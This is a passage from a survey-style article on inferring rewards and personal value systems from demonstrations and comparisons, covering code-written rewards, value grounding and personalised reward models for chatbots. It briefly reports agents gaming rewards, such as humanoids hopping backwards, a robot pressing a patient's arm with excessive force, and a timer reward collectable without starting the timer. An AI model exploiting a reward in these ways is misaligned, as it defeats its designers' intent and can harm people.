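| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door at a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

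GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 levels. It sometimes beat the true reward, probably because the true reward came only at the end, while GRACE's also rose as the agent got closer to the goal. Of the three new levels, two were too hard for any method, and on the third GRACE had less than half the success rate of the true reward. With only one informative new level, it is hard to tell whether the language model relied on having seen the older levels.

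The second benchmark was MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which artificial bodies learn to move. On Ant, GRACE scored 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model, compared with 5,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. On Humanoid, which has many more measurements, GRACE scored at most 5,921 and GAIL scored 6,521. The researchers suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. Each MuJoCo reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

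The third benchmark used recordings of people operating the clock app on an Android phone, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 of each of two stopwatch tasks. The rewards separated the expert states from the negative examples perfectly. But the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, so part of the task was just to tell the clock app from other apps.

### A reward for setting a timer

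The timer reward is about 220 lines long, but its main logic is short. In simplified form:

```
if digits_entered == digits_requested:
    return 100
reward = 0.2 if timer_tab_is_open else 0
reward += 0.7 * matching_first_digits / number_of_digits_requested
return reward
```

To set a six-hour timer, the user has to enter 6, 0, 0, 0, 0. The reward is 0.2 once the timer tab is open, 0.34 after the 6, 0.48 after the first 0, and 100 when all the digits are right. A reader can also see that the full reward arrives before the timer starts, and may object that an agent could collect it and leave the timer stopped.

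Most of the other lines extract times from instructions and from the screen, and they contain assumptions that are easy to miss. If the instruction contains no digits, the program assumes 60 seconds. So if a user asks for "half an hour", the agent gets the full reward for setting a one-minute timer. The language model wrote that default, and no demonstration contradicted it.

The search can correct a wrong assumption only if it causes errors on the examples. In one BabyAI run, the language model used the wrong code for a colour and corrected it after receiving the errors. But Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE often ignored the order in which an agent had to open two doors, and that in the sorting task it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. An example of the wrong behaviour would fix either reward, but a person or program has to produce that example.

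Shorter code isn't always easier to understand. The published reward for Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo robot, has only about 36 lines, but it refers to "feature 0" and "feature 5" because the researchers did not describe the measurements to the language model. One of the model's comments describes a bonus when feature 0 is negative, but the code lowers the reward by 2.5 when the feature is −1 and by only 2 when it is +1.

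When GRACE learned many BabyAI tasks at once, it wrote fewer new functions after about ten rounds and mostly reused existing ones. A reader can check each shared function just once, but a mistake in one affects every task that uses it. The researchers did not test whether people could understand the code.

Writing rewards as code doesn't solve the problem of missing features either. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that a reward program can do exactly what it was written to do and still be misaligned, because the available variables leave out something important.

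### When the experts want different things

Sapora and colleagues did not test GRACE on demonstrators who disagree. A bot solved the BabyAI levels, and the phone users were all completing the task they had been given.

A reward program could get a high fitness score in GRACE without capturing how the drivers differ. Suppose the expert examples were a mixture of trips by the cautious and the hurried driver, and the negative examples came from a car that steered at random. A reward for getting closer to the destination could separate the two sets almost perfectly. Adding a term for close passes would then barely improve the score, even though close passes are exactly what the drivers disagree about. Running GRACE separately for each driver would not necessarily help, because either driver's trips are easy to tell from random steering. The hurried driver's trips could serve as negative examples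 for the cautious driver, but then the program would also penalise whatever the two have in common.

It may be better to have the language model write the features and use IRL to find each person's weights. *ELEMENTAL* (2024) divides the work this way, but for one task at a time and not for people with different values. A model that can process images writes code that computes the features, IRL fits a reward to the demonstrations, and the program compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations and revises the features. Each driver could have different weights on the same features. This might lose little flexibility, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems in which language models write rewards, found that most such rewards are already weighted sums and that later revisions mostly adjust the weights.

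Programs can also describe individuals directly. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write many short programs that might explain a few observed actions, then used Bayes' rule to favour those that fitted best. In a grid world, the method predicted people's next actions about as well as other people could. But the programs describe routines, such as carrying toys to chairs, and two people with the same routine might want different things from an assistant. Policy trees have the same limitation.

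### Reading, predicting and correcting

Interpretability can mean that a person can read a model, use it to predict what the system will do, or correct it. People often take evidence for one of these abilities as evidence for all three. The students who worked through the trees could read a small model and predict its output, which was also the system's action because the tree was a policy.

Someone could understand every line of a reward written as code and still not foresee what an agent will do, because the agent may find an unexpected way to collect the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives examples from simulated humanoids, whose standard rewards for walking and crawling are supposed to make them move as a person would. Two simple scripts earned at least 75% of the reward for their task by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. In a simulated care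 task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, though at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Showing users the resulting behaviour alongside the code would help. Researchers also need to measure what people understand, and *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that there was no comprehensive way to do this for rewards.

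People who can predict a model's output can still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, and some people also saw the weights.

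People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But in the first experiment, they were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers think the extra detail distracted people from the unusual layout. When they flagged unusual apartments with a note, the disadvantage almost disappeared. A system that shows drivers their reward weights should probably also flag trips unlike any in its data.

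Even a user who notices the mistake needs a way to fix it. Kalra and Brown left repairing a faulty reward tree to future work. In the personalised policy tree, changing a shared question for one scheduler could change the predictions for all the others. A programmer could easily correct the half-hour mistake in GRACE's timer reward, but most phone users could not. They would more likely describe the problem to a language model, have it change the code, and then need to check that the new version does what they asked. Checking is easier if the reward has a separate component for each value the user can name, such as safety or speed, as in the studies in the next section.

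## Simulated firefighters and drivers: learning what values mean and how people rank them

Two drivers who both value safety may still drive differently, either because they disagree about what counts as safe or because they differ in how much time they would give up for it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. A value grounding defines what each named value means in a given setting, as a score for behaviour. A person's value system is how much importance that person gives to each value. In a follow-up study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned one grounding for a whole society and a separate value system for each group within it.

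### One traveller and two routes

In a decision problem, the grounding is a reward vector, which is a list of reward functions with one entry per value. A trajectory's score on a value is the sum of that value's rewards along the way. A value system is a list of weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Person j's reward function combines the two:

R_j(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

The reward is a weighted sum, as in Abbeel and Ng, but of value scores instead of hand-picked features. Inferring several reward functions and their weights from behaviour is called multi-objective IRL. Shah and colleagues describe the usual setting as one where experts share the features but have private weights.

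In the journal paper's example, a traveller chooses between a short trip through a congested city centre and a longer one on the highway. The values are efficiency, measured by time, and sustainability, measured by fuel. The scores are negative because using less time and fuel is better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (0.67, 0.33) | Total with weights (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
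| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.87 | −1.84 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.80 | −1.92 |

The traveller with weights (0.67, 0.33) cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, but still takes the less efficient route because it saves enough fuel to outweigh the lost efficiency. A system that used only the order of this traveller's values would recommend the wrong route. The more efficient city route becomes better when the weight on efficiency exceeds about 73%.

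These percentages depend on the units. If an engineer doubled all the efficiency scores, the same traveller would need weights of (0.5, 0.5) to make the same choices. One value can therefore appear twice as important as another, or equally important, for the same person. A weight is informative only together with the grounding, or when compared with the weights of other people who share that grounding.

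### Comparisons for the meanings, demonstrations for the weights

In the journal paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn the grounding from pairwise comparisons, then the weights from demonstrations. They avoid demonstrations in the first stage because optimal behaviour may only separate the best option from the rest. Suppose an expert in safe driving always takes the highway. Any safety score that ranks the highway above the city and the country lane fits this behaviour, so the expert's choices don't show which of the other two is safer, which the assistant would need to know if the highway closed.

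Asking the expert to compare the city with the lane settles their order, but a combined score also depends on the size of the difference. If the learner knew only that the city route is more efficient than the highway, it might assume a gap of 3 units where the real gap is 0.3, and then send the traveller through the city. So the researchers have the expert state how much better one trajectory is, as a number between 0 and 1:

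y = exp(A(τ)) / [exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′))]

Here A(τ) is the trajectory's true score on the value in question. When the city route is compared with the highway, y is 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, but y is a degree of preference rather than a probability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of such comparisons connects all the trajectories, a learner that fits them perfectly recovers every score up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. If the score is also a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough.

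Few people could say that one route is 0.57 more efficient than another. The researchers suggest having people rate each trajectory on a scale and using the ratings in the formula in place of A. Ratings are much easier to give, but one step on the scale then counts as one unit of reward, so a ten-point scale would exaggerate differences that a five-point scale would not.

With the grounding in place, maximum entropy IRL finds each person's weights from demonstrations.

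### Firefighters with two values

The first test was a simulated fire in a high-rise building, and it involved two values. Professionalism means following good practice, and proximity means doing whatever it takes to save lives. The researchers wrote the true scores for both values by hand. In a high-intensity fire, when the firefighter knows little about the building, evacuating people scores 0.4 for professionalism and 1 for proximity, while containing the fire scores 0.8 and 0.2. Looking one step ahead, a firefighter who gives professionalism a weight of 0.8 and proximity 0.2 would contain the fire, and one with the reverse weights would evacuate people.

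The program learned to score trajectories from 10,000 compared pairs per value. Its scores put about 99% of new pairs in the right order with each of the six sets of weights the researchers applied. IRL then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002. The recovered value systems also ordered more than 99% of random pairs correctly, including pairs of poor trajectories that no firefighter would choose.

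This result narrows the objection to learning from demonstrations. Optimal behaviour reveals little about what a value means, but once the meanings are known, good behaviour can be enough to find the one number that remains unknown when there are two values. However, the researchers made the test easier by giving the program each firefighter's complete policy, which amounts to watching the same person forever, instead of a sample of trajectories.

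The hand-written scores also show how easily a grounding can go wrong. According to the text, evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. But the published formula subtracts 0.1 from professionalism when the firefighter knows the building well. This is probably a mistake, and a reader can catch it because the formula is short. Nobody would see the same mistake in the learned version, which is a neural network with three hidden layers.

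### Correlated values on Shanghai roads

The other test used a map of 714 road segments from Shanghai, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. Learning the grounding was easy here because each value corresponded directly to one of the three features that the program received. For example, it only had to learn that efficiency means travel time. The program ordered every test pair correctly.

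The weights were harder to learn. Fast roads use less fuel in this simulation, so a road that is good for efficiency is usually good for sustainability too. The table shows the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | New pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.15, 0.41, 0.45) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.13, 0.70, 0.18) | 98.3% |
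| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.54, 0.32, 0.14) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.34, 0.35, 0.31) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 99.8% |

The learned policies chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties. But the program gave sustainability 15% of the weight for the driver in the top row, who doesn't care about it at all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that the program can shift weight between the two correlated values because different combinations of weights account for the same trips.

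The error is harmless as long as routes that use less fuel also take less time. But if a new road saved a lot of fuel and took longer, with no difference in comfort, a system using the learned weights would accept an extra unit of travel time to save just over three units of fuel. The driver would not accept the extra time for any fuel saving. The robot that confused a bowl with a laptop made the same kind of mistake. The mistake is more awkward when the weight is labelled as a value, because the driver may read the 15% as a finding about their character. Asking the driver to compare a few imaginary routes that are fast but wasteful, or slow but economical, would separate the two weights.

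### From one person to a society

In the follow-up study, the program learns from many agents at once and uses comparisons to learn the values' weights as well as their meanings. For each pair of trajectories, an agent says which one it prefers overall and which one does better on each value. The agent can also declare a tie, but it no longer has to say how much better one trajectory is. The overall preferences provide some of that missing information, because the program also adjusts the meanings to fit them.

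The program has three aims, and each depends on how often two rankings put a pair of trajectories in a different order:

- Coherence measures how well the shared meaning of a value matches what the agents say about it. It is 1 minus the average share of pairs on which the grounding and an agent disagree about that value.
- Representativeness measures how well the clusters fit their members. It is 1 minus the average share of pairs on which an agent's overall preference differs from that of its cluster.
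- Conciseness measures whether the clusters are worth keeping apart. It is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree.

Giving every agent its own cluster would maximise representativeness but could leave many clusters nearly identical. The researchers therefore put coherence first, and among groundings with the highest coherence they look for the clusters that minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

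Their algorithm, SVSL-P, works towards this as follows:

1. Start from a fixed set of comparisons. Use expectation maximisation, with occasional random changes to escape poor solutions, until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85.
2. Let a simulated agent act in the environment, following the current policy for one of the clusters, and record what it does.
3. At regular intervals, show a random group of agents some pairs of these new trajectories and collect their answers.
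4. Move each agent to the cluster that best predicts its preferences, and merge clusters whose weights are almost the same.
5. Adjust the grounding and the clusters' weights to fit the answers. If the grounding's fit to a value gets worse, give more importance to the answers about that value.
6. Improve the policy, which takes the weights as an input and so can serve every cluster. Return to step 2.

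Steps 2 and 3 are included because a reward that fits a fixed set of comparisons may fail when a program optimises it. The experiments strongly support this. When the researchers tested a version that asked no new questions on the firefighter task, its clusters ordered 91.5% of held-out pairs as their members did, but its policies lost up to about 47 units of reward. The best policies earn between about 5 and 7.5. A loss that size suggests that the simulated firefighter repeated useless actions, which cost a point each, until the 50-step limit.

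The new questions add a lot of work, though. The published settings for the firefighter task imply that each agent judges about 88,000 pairs of trajectories, which would take a person more than 240 hours at ten seconds a pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that PbMORL, the closest alternative to their method, is more demanding in another way, because it needs someone who can answer for any possible set of weights. With SVSL-P, agents answer only about their own preferences and their own understanding of the values. The researchers also say that real applications will need fewer questions.

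### Policies that no other policy beats

The researchers judged the policies using the Pareto front. A policy is on the front if no other policy does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Suppose four policies score (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) and (3, 3) for professionalism and proximity. The (3, 3) policy is not on the front because (4, 4) is better on both values. The other three are on the front because improving on one value means giving up some of the other.

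Maximizing a weighted sum cannot select every policy on the Pareto front. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. If the weights sum to 1, the third policy always totals 4, while at least one of the others totals 5 or more. The policies that some set of weights would select form the convex coverage set, and all the simulated agents in the study came from this set.

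One environment had 15 simulated firefighters, three for each of five value systems. The other had 28 simulated drivers, two for each of 14 value systems, who balanced achievement (reaching the destination), safety for pedestrians, and comfort. The table compares the average results of SVSL-P and PbMORL over ten runs. The last row shows the largest loss in reward, across all sets of weights, from being limited to the clusters' policies.

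| Measure | Firefighters, PbMORL | Firefighters, SVSL-P | Drivers, PbMORL | Drivers, SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Lowest coherence of any value | 0.863 | 0.951 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Conciseness | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Number of clusters | 2 to 4 | 4 or 5 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 6 |
| Largest loss | 1.24 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 1.52 |

For the firefighters, SVSL-P was clearly better. It usually found four of the five groups, while PbMORL often found only two. For the drivers, SVSL-P's gain in representativeness was only 0.018, little more than the standard deviation between runs (0.013 for both methods). SVSL-P also used fewer clusters, but with 14 true value systems and at most six clusters, many drivers had to share a reward with others whose weights differed.

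On average, only 47.1% of SVSL-P's firefighter clusters had policies exactly on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. The policies off the front were still close to it, with a largest loss of only about 3% of what a good policy earns. Sometimes two clusters with different weights led to the same policy, so a user could move from one to the other and notice no change in what the system does.

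The most worrying result is the coherence of 0.748 for comfort. All the simulated drivers had the same idea of comfort, so a perfect learner would have scored 1. The system ranked about a quarter of the pairs of trips differently from the drivers. Representativeness was still 0.908, so a system can predict people's overall choices quite well while learning an inaccurate meaning for one of the values it names. A driver who reads that comfort makes up 30% of their value system would reasonably assume that "comfort" has the meaning they give it. Showing the driver a few pairs of trips, and which trip in each pair the system rates as more comfortable, would be a better check than showing the weight alone.

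### Several experts and no named values

Other methods learn from several experts' demonstrations without asking about values by name. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, using the neural method AIRL. One person then chooses the better trajectory in each of a series of pairs, and the program infers from these choices how much weight to give each expert's reward. It looks for pairs where either choice would rule out many of the remaining possible weightings.

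In one simulation, an agent had to rescue six people and otherwise spend its time at a fire extinguisher. After only 25 questions, the agent trained with *MORAL* rescued 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained with a standard method, which learns one reward from comparisons alone, rescued 5.62 people and spent 12 steps there, even after 1,000 questions. But the comparison favours *MORAL*, which also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a ready-made reward for using the extinguisher.

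In another simulation, one expert helped people, the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided breaking vases. The researchers then trained an agent on the two experts' rewards and always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer and fewer, because any mixture of the two rewards penalised broken vases, whatever preferences the researchers gave. This protects against a malicious user, but it also prevents an honest user from getting anything that none of the experts wanted.

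*MORAL* gives each expert a weight, whereas SVSL-P gives each value a weight. A description like "70% like the expert who helped people" is easy to understand when there are two experts with obvious goals, but it would mean very little with 28 drivers. Peschl and colleagues also acknowledge that learning a reward for every expert may be infeasible with large datasets. *MORAL* leaves the final trade-off to one person, so serving another person requires more questions and retraining. However, nobody has to name the values beforehand or judge trajectories on each of them. For example, both rewards included the experts' shared concern for vases, although no one had listed it.

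*Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a shared grounding. Its method, multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, infers a reward vector for each expert and penalises differences between these vectors, which makes the experts' meanings more similar without forcing them to be identical. This agreement lets the method adapt to preferences it has not seen. Some trajectories must be labelled with the demonstrator's preferences, but a second network can predict the labels for the rest. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts with even less. It uses demonstrations from two experts, such as one who prefers speed and one who prefers saving energy, to produce a range of compromise policies between them.

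### Who names the values and who defines them

Both studies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with a list of values that people have already chosen. The researchers cite existing ways to draw up such a list, including discussions with the people affected and analysis of texts. SVSL-P can learn what "comfort" means, but if quiet streets aren't on the list, it can't discover that some drivers care about them. It would probably spread those drivers' preference across the listed values, as IRL does with any missing feature.

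The method also needs people to judge each value separately from their overall preference. That seems manageable for comfort but is harder for professionalism. Someone may also call a route safer because they like it. If many people did this, the learned meaning of safety would partly reflect what most of them prefer.

The researchers assume that people nearly agree on what each value means. They consider this realistic in some fields, such as medicine, but not in every multicultural society. They give the example of fairness, which can reasonably mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work.

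When people mean different things by the same value, a shared grounding can misrepresent those in the minority. Suppose Ana and Ben both give speed and safety a weight of 0.5. The highway scores 1 for speed and the village road 0. Ben thinks low speeds are safe, so he scores the village road 1.5 for safety and the highway 0. Ana thinks roads with few junctions are safe, so she scores the highway 1 and the village road 0. Ben takes the village road and Ana takes the highway. If the shared grounding uses Ben's safety scores, Ana's choice fits only if her weight for safety is below 0.4. The system would infer that Ana cares less about safety than Ben does, even though she chose the highway partly because she considers it safer.

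Ana's answers about safety would reveal the problem, but average coherence could hide it. If two of the 28 drivers disagreed with the grounding on half of all pairs, average coherence would fall by less than 0.04. An engineer should look at each person's coherence separately. The researchers suggest learning a grounding for each person in future work. This would represent Ana correctly but make her weights harder to compare with Ben's.

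### Fixed weights and simulated people

Weights that never change and are never negative exclude some ordinary preferences. A firefighter who insists on a reasonable amount of both values would choose the policy that scores (4, 4), but no weights can represent this choice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also mention drivers who usually favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. A neural network could combine the values in more complicated ways, but it would be much harder to interpret. The researchers would rather use different weights under conditions a person can understand, such as one set for the city and another for the highway. Because weights cannot be negative, the model also cannot represent someone like Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver, who wanted collisions.

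The researchers built the simulated agents to satisfy all these assumptions. Each agent had fixed weights on the listed values and shared its exact weights with one or two others, so there were real clusters to find. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover much of this structure when it exists, but they don't show that people's values have it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested a similar approach on real data about single decisions, but not yet on real sequences of decisions.

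Real people would also give inconsistent answers. In *MORAL*'s simulations, replacing just a tenth of the answers with random ones made the agent's behaviour match the requested priorities much less closely. SVSL-P might cope better because it pools answers from many people, but a small group with unusual values would have few members to average out mistakes.

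## Personal reward models for users of language models

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave their simulated drivers known value systems, but nobody has written down what chatbot users want. Users also often want different things. For example, one person who asks how vaccines work might want two sentences and another two pages.

In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The usual reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to everyone's pooled comparisons. If half the judges prefer detailed answers and half prefer concise ones, it scores both kinds the same, just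 as the pooled reward gave the same score to the fast trip and the careful one.

Headlines, emails or reviews that a user has written can serve as demonstrations of what that user wants, and the user's choices between answers can serve as comparisons.

### Ranking drafts by what the user wrote

A user's writing doesn't show what they would have rejected. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a language model to supply alternatives, generating 64 drafts for each request with some of the user's history in the prompt. They score each draft by its ROUGE-L overlap with the user's own text, which measures how many words the two share in the same order. They then train a small neural network, the ranker, to predict these scores from the language model's internal representations of the request, the history and the draft. For a new request, where the user's own text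 doesn't exist yet, they choose the draft for which the ranker predicts the highest score.

The researchers tested this on nine datasets, including news headlines, titles of research papers, tweets and explanations of why a product suits a user. The best of the 64 drafts was much better than a typical single draft, but general reward models mostly failed to find it, even when given the user's history. The best of four such models captured at most 23% of the possible improvement, and none of it on long answers to questions. The ranker chose better drafts than all four on every dataset, although it was more than two hundred times smaller.

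The ranker may have learned little about individuals, though. When the researchers replaced each user's data with another user's on the three datasets of product explanations, the ROUGE-L score of the chosen drafts changed by at most 0.0008. By comparison, the ranker's lead over the best general reward model on one of these datasets was 0.048. The swap made equally little difference to the personalised reward models they trained for comparison. Ma, Zhang and Zhao explain that the drafts were already personal, because the language model had the user's history when it wrote them. The ranker probably adds knowledge of how people on that site write in general, which is useful but isn't a personal reward function.

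In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini-3-Flash, rather than users, write the reference texts for the three question-answering datasets. The model wrote them to fit criteria drawn from each user's account of what they needed.

Even a user's own writing reflects skill as well as taste. Someone who writes stiff emails in a second language may want an assistant to make them sound different. A ranker trained to score drafts by their similarity to that person's past emails would favour the stiff drafts.

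### Inferring a hidden variable from a few choices

Comparisons avoid part of this problem because they show which answer a person would rather receive. Many current methods follow *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which adds a hidden variable z to the reward model, so the reward of answer a to prompt x becomes R(x, a, z). The variable is a list of numbers that represents whatever makes one user's preferences different from another's.

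An encoder network takes a few comparisons by the same user and returns a probability distribution over a latent variable z. A second network computes the reward for a given z. Training adjusts both networks so that the inferred z helps predict the user's choices, and penalizes distributions far from a prior shared by all users.

Paleja and colleagues' program had to fit such a list for each new person, but here the encoder produces the list directly. The spread of the distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is, so the program can choose the questions that would reveal most about the user. Poddar and colleagues report that their method improved on earlier ones by 10 to 25% on language datasets with conflicting preferences.

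The learned rewards can also be much larger for some users than for others, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. The researchers solved this by keeping all users' rewards within the same bounds. The values of z have no names, so a user can't read them or object to them.

### Users who reveal the features

Another group of methods keeps the weighted sum of features:

R_i(x, a) = λ_i · φ(x, a)

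The features φ are the same for everyone, and λ_i is user i's list of weights. Abbeel and Ng chose their features by hand, but here a neural network learns them from the same comparisons that determine the weights.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) works out when a system can learn both the features and the weights efficiently. In each round, a user arrives with a prompt and the system shows a few answers, favouring those it currently estimates to have high reward. The user picks one, and the system refits all the features and weights. The loss for the round is the user's true reward for the best answer minus their true reward for the answer the system rates highest.

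Kang's condition is that the users' weights span every direction in the space of features that can change somebody's best answer. If they do, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow. Otherwise, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learner in a broad class. When the set of comparisons is fixed, the number needed to bring the expected loss below ε grows only with log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in loss requires about the same number of extra comparisons.

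Suppose that answers have two features, detail and warmth, and that every current user weights them equally. Some users have weights (1, 1), and others, who choose more consistently, have (2, 2). Their choices depend only on the sum of detail and warmth, so the program can learn to score answers by that sum but has no evidence about how to weight each feature separately. Then a new user joins who has weights (2, −1), wanting detail and finding warmth a distraction.

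| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Sum | Newcomer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The newcomer picks A over B. Since A has the lower sum, the program infers that the newcomer dislikes whatever the sum measures. It therefore recommends D over C, which gives the newcomer two units less reward than C would. No weight on the sum can fit both of the newcomer's preferences, so the program would have to relearn its features from the newcomer's choices alone, which takes far more data than fitting two weights.

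If some earlier users had had weights (1, 1) and others (2, 1), the program could have separated the two features before the newcomer arrived. By Kang's test, users are guaranteed to be diverse enough if the average of the matrix λλᵀ over all of them has full rank. The determinant of this average is 0 when everyone has weights (1, 1), so the test fails, but an even mix of (1, 1) and (2, 1) raises it to 0.25, so the test succeeds.

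The robot that confused a bowl with a laptop had a similar gap in its data. Here, though, detail and warmth vary freely from answer to answer, and the gap comes from the people, so showing the same people more varied answers would not close it.

### What the theorem assumes

Kang assumes a finite set of users, a record of who made each choice, and choices that follow the Boltzmann rule. The network must be able to represent the true features, and the parameters must lie in a closed and bounded range. For each user, one answer to each prompt must also beat all the others by at least a fixed margin. Kang defends the margin by arguing that people can't reliably judge tiny differences in quality, but two good answers to the same prompt are often nearly tied.

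These assumptions do not seem to make diversity necessary, because the theorem counts only the losses of existing users. If two versions of the features give every existing user the same rewards, they also give them the same best answers, so confusing the two versions harms none of them. The fixed margin and the bounded range of parameters rule out cases where the rewards are almost the same but the best answers differ. Kang's result for a fixed set of comparisons requires only the margin and regularity assumptions, not diversity. In the example, too, the users with equal weights get the answers they want, and the loss falls on the newcomer, whom the theorem does not cover.

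So in practice, a diverse population is useful mostly for serving people who join later. Chen and colleagues gave a similar warning about their robot's library of strategies.

Learning that is efficient in this sense can still take a lot of data. Kang simulated ten users whose rewards had ten features. Most of the losses came early, but in the quickest of three runs the last wrong recommendation came after 102,781 choices, or about 10,000 per user.

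### Experts that a person can describe

The learned features in Kang's model have no names either. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined whether the hidden parts of a reward model can be made readable, and at what cost. They used a mixture of experts, in which several small reward functions score each answer and a router decides from the prompt how much each one counts:

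R(x, a) = π₁(x)R₁(x, a) + π₂(x)R₂(x, a) + …

With conventional training, the router gave all the experts nearly equal weight, and the experts behaved much alike. The researchers kept the same architecture and data but added three penalties to the training objective. The first penalises the router for using many experts on any one prompt, the second for using some experts more than others overall, and the third penalises experts whose preferences between answers are correlated. The resulting mixture is sparse, meaning that most experts have almost no weight on a given prompt.

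They first trained both versions, each with five experts, on questions from four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The models did not receive the category labels. To measure an expert's purity, they took the 50 prompts routed most strongly to it and calculated the share that belonged to its main category.

| Measure | Conventional mixture | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
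| Accuracy on the four categories | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy on a larger, general dataset | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy on new preferences, before adapting | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy on new preferences, after 50 examples | 53.5% | 72.1% |

The last two rows come from a test of personalisation. The researchers froze the experts in models trained on the larger dataset and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of a single preference, such as humour or scientific rigour. Across seven preferences, the sparse mixture gained an average of 25.8 points and the conventional one 9.6.

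Readability therefore lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on the small dataset and about one point on the large one, far less than making Paleja and colleagues' taxi tree readable did. Wang, Mu and colleagues trace the loss on the small dataset mainly to the router, which often failed to give the most weight to the best expert in the two broadest categories. The sparse mixture is thus slightly worse for a user with ordinary preferences, but after a few dozen examples it could be much better for a user whose preferences differ sharply from the average.

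However, each set of 50 examples illustrated a single named preference rather than one person's choices. Somebody who likes humour in some answers and rigour in others would choose much less consistently. On PersonalLLM, a dataset organised by user, the sparse mixture gained only 2.5 points from adapting, although the conventional mixture lost 0.7.

It's also unclear how much of the gain depends on readability. The penalties make the experts different, and different experts are more useful to a router than near copies, even if no one can describe them. The experiment shows that separating the experts helps make a model both readable and adaptable, so a designer doesn't always have to choose between the two.

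The descriptions concern topics more than values. A language model summarised each expert in the larger system from the prompts routed to that expert, producing descriptions such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". A user can learn from this when an expert applies but not what it rewards, which would be visible in a reward written as code. The summaries also matched the router's behaviour only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the conventional mixture.

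In a separate test, the researchers identified the expert most associated with a preference and gave it all the weight. This corrected more than 60% of the predictions for that preference that were wrong without the expert. An engineer could therefore adjust the experts' weights to control the model's predictions, though raising the weight of randomly chosen experts also changed many predictions.

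### When one reward for everybody does as well

All these methods assume that a personal reward model will beat a shared one. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this on two datasets. In TLDR, each user prefers one of two summary styles. PRISM covers a wider range of preferences, and its training set has 1,232 users who made about 22 comparisons each. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the preferred answer higher for users who were not in the training data.

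| Reward model | TLDR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| PAL (personalised) | 87.0% | 70.7% |
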